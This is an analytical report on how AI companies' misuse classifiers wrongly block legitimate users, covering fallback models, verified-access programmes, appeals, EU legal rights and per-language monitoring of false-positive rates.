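Retraining took Anthropic about two months in biology. In the meantime, a defender can reduce the harm of each error by falling back to a weaker model, if that model is also safe to give a misuser. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers fired on every set of hacking tasks, so an attacker using Fable 5.1 would have got little more help than Opus 4.8 could provide. If even a weaker model's answer could do grave harm, the defender may have to refuse.

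A softer response also affects where to set the cut-off. In the earlier comparison, the stricter cut-off was worthwhile if one missed misuse was more than 140 times as bad as one wrongful block. If a fallback does a tenth of the harm of a block and stops misuse equally well, that figure falls to 14. However, the defender may then flag ten times as many legitimate users because each error seems minor, which would return the total burden to its original level.

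The defender can also restrict fewer people at once. *Cybersecurity checks* describes how a customer can lose access to OpenAI's specialised security models through the API, the interface developers build on, after suspicious activity. If the customer has not assigned each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. With identifiers, it may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If one person at a firm with 500 users triggered a seven-day restriction, the firm would lose 3,500 user-days of access without identifiers and seven with them.

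OpenAI said in its early instructions for GPT-5.3-Codex that it planned to check individual requests rather than accounts in most cases. It has not fully made this change, since the extra checks on GPT-5.6 can still apply to everything an account sends.

Users need to know when they have received the softer response, or they may blame their own work for a poor answer. OpenAI identified the responding model in its request logs and put a notice in its coding tool. Even with a notice, an interruption can disrupt a user's work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Perla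 has a commercial interest in customers using several models, but the interrupted tasks and his users' wish to rely less on Claude are signs that a "soft" response is harsher on users than the defender thinks.

### Verified access as a second route

A user whose legitimate work keeps resembling misuse may need a lasting exemption. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax some safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. The table combines OpenAI's instructions from August 2026 with Anthropic's, updated in October.

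| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations; the specialised level needs separate approval | Individuals at the lowest of three tiers; organisations at all three |
| Proof of identity | An identity check, or a review of the whole organisation for large customers | A physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number |
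| Plan or device | A physical security key for individuals | A paid plan and a phone with a camera; stronger login security for organisations from 15 December |
| Target for a decision | None given | Two days for the lowest tier, two weeks for the middle one |
| After a refusal | No retry or appeal | A new application after seven days |

The lowest tier of Anthropic's programme covers malware analysis and responding to attacks. Authorised penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems, requires the middle tier, which is closed to individuals. Without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. A skilled, honest tester who works alone may therefore be unable to qualify. Anthropic also warns that a LinkedIn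 profile or a screenshot is usually not enough evidence.

Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus models. It also said it had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme developed with the US government. When Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, appeared in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others, and by November organisations could apply. For several months, a vaccine researcher outside the United States had little chance of using the strongest model in their work.

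Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests from a few early cases that people get approved because they have published work connected to a known organisation.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described a worse experience. He had passed the identity check run by the vendor Persona, but OpenAI's page still showed a message that his identity could not be verified or his account was ineligible. He said that he had retried four or five times, that a colleague had succeeded after trying several devices, and that Anthropic had approved him at once. He suspected a software fault caused by an earlier application of the wrong type. The thread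 is one person's complaint and doesn't show how often this happens.

### Does the second route exclude the same people?

The programmes exempt professionals from safeguards in their field, so whether they help a wrongly blocked user depends on why the first screen failed. An English-speaking engineer at an established firm, blocked because her work involves vulnerabilities, is well placed to prove her profession. The programmes offer nothing to someone whose health question was blocked because a classifier misread Bengali, since that person has nothing comparable to prove.

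Some applicants may also fail these requirements for the same reason they failed an earlier record lookup. Anthropic asks that the name on the evidence match the applicant's, which is harder for people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. The photo ID requirement excludes people without an accepted document, and a paid plan or a security key costs the same for someone on a Lagos salary as for someone on a London salary.

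To see how a verified route would affect the gap, suppose the hypothetical service opens one. In group A, 60% of wrongly blocked users qualify and apply, compared with 30% in group B. The identity check from the earlier example then rejects 9.9% of genuine people in A and 18.9% in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked at first | 4,495 | 1,499 |
| Qualify and apply | 2,697 | 450 |
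| Regain access | 2,430 | 365 |
| Still blocked | 2,065 | 1,134 |
| Remaining false-positive rate | 0.23% | 1.14% |

Both groups are better off with the route than without it, which is a good reason to keep it. But legitimate members of B are now about five times as likely as those of A to remain blocked, up from three times before. To detect this, the defender has to count the blocked users who never apply as well as the applicants who pass.

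A defender can narrow the gap by accepting different kinds of proof, such as a reference from an employer or a long record of harmless use. It can also let people retry and tell them which step they failed. Attackers can exploit detailed explanations, but telling someone that their photo was blurred reveals little.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked while doing permitted work. In a September 2026 email to a member of its cyber programme, Anthropic described a form for reporting suspected false positives so that staff can review the specific block.

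### Appeals and what they can correct

An appeal has to review the specific block, because that is what the screen got wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a privacy policy under which it may ask some users for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and was meant to let them appeal instead of being suspended outright.

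An ID can correct an error about identity, such as mistaking an adult for a child or a customer for a fake account, but it reveals little about intent. An honest chemist and a poisoner can both have valid passports, so a reviewer judging whether a request was legitimate has to read the request. Some people will also refuse to upload a document. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention and its links to the investor Peter Thiel. A company that treats refusal as a sign of guilt will count these people as correctly blocked.

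An appeal is worth making only if the reply comes quickly. OpenAI tells API customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day restriction ends. A reply that takes a week comes too late to help, even if the reviewer agrees with the customer.

### Rights to reasons under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to an explanation and a right to complain, but the two rights apply to different services. The right to an explanation, in Article 17, applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. When such a service removes content, suspends access or closes an account because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms, it must give a specific explanation of the facts, the rule it applied, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision.

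Article 20 covers online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. They must offer a free complaints process for at least six months after a decision, and may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. Small companies are largely exempt. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

Facebook and Instagram clearly fall under these rules. A private conversation with an AI assistant does not reach the public, so the right to complain under Article 20 probably does not cover an ordinary ban from Claude or ChatGPT. It is less clear whether the right to reasons under Article 17 does. An assistant stores conversations and uploaded files, which looks like hosting, but a company could argue that storage is incidental to generating answers. Even if Article 17 applies, it covers decisions based on what the user provided,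 so it may not cover a ban for being in the wrong country or failing an identity check.

Data-protection law may fill part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A freelancer who loses an account needed for work has a plausible claim, while someone switched to a weaker model for one answer probably doesn't.

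### Who appeals, and who reads the appeal

There appear to be no published figures on the languages or regions of users who appeal against AI companies' blocks. The known complaints come mostly from people unusually well placed to complain, such as the security researcher, who had a support case number and a colleague to compare notes with. OpenAI asks Daybreak users who need help to provide details such as an organisation ID, a request ID, the time of the error and a description of the task. A professional developer can do this easily, but a new user writing in a second language may give up.

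The defender can measure the problem by reviewing a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed. If reviewers find mistakes as often in that sample as among appealed cases, a low appeal rate shows that people are not using the process and is not evidence that the screen is accurate. If a group rarely appeals, the defender should review its blocks without waiting for appeals. In the hypothetical service, the screen flags 1,589 members of group B. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in about 265 hours, or less than seven working weeks.

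That reviewer has to know the language or dialect, or they may repeat the machine's error for group B. Translation software helps with plain statements but can lose the irony, slang or reclaimed word that caused the block. For rare languages, several companies could share a pool of trained reviewers, provided they protect users' private messages. A defender can check the reviewers by mixing in cases with known answers and comparing accuracy across languages.

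### What to monitor

The defender should decide which results will trigger action before it sees them, and allow for chance. Suppose it decides that no language may have a false-positive rate above 1.5% and tests each with 1,550 harmless requests. A screen with a rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag about 23 of them on average, and would flag 34 or more in fewer than one test in 40. A count of 34 is therefore a sound reason to act. A count of 25 could easily be chance, so the defender should test again.

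It also needs a fixed set of test requests labeled under both the old rules and the new ones. It can then distinguish the effect of a better classifier from that of a more permissive policy. The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 does not separate the two. For permanent monitoring, language and region are more practical categories than ethnicity, given the EU's deletion rule for sensitive data.

The triggers below are suggestions that a defender should adapt to the harm at stake.

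| What to record for each language and region | What should trigger a change |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate on native-written harmless requests | The rate exceeds the chosen limit by more than chance would explain: retrain or adjust the cut-off |
| Recall on harmful requests in the same language | A clear fall after an update: withdraw the update or retrain again |
| Severity of blocks and days until access returns | The typical delay is twice that of the fastest group: add reviewers or soften the response |
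| Wrongful blocks per person | The same user is wrongly flagged three times: record the clearance so that later checks can use it |
| Blocked users who qualify for the second route, apply and pass | A group's completion rate is below 80% of the highest group's: accept other proof or repair the failing step |
| Mistakes found in appealed blocks and in a random sample of the rest | Mistakes are about as common in both: review blocks without waiting for appeals |
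| Reviewers' accuracy on cases with known answers | Accuracy is clearly lower in one language: retrain or replace the reviewers and reopen recent decisions |
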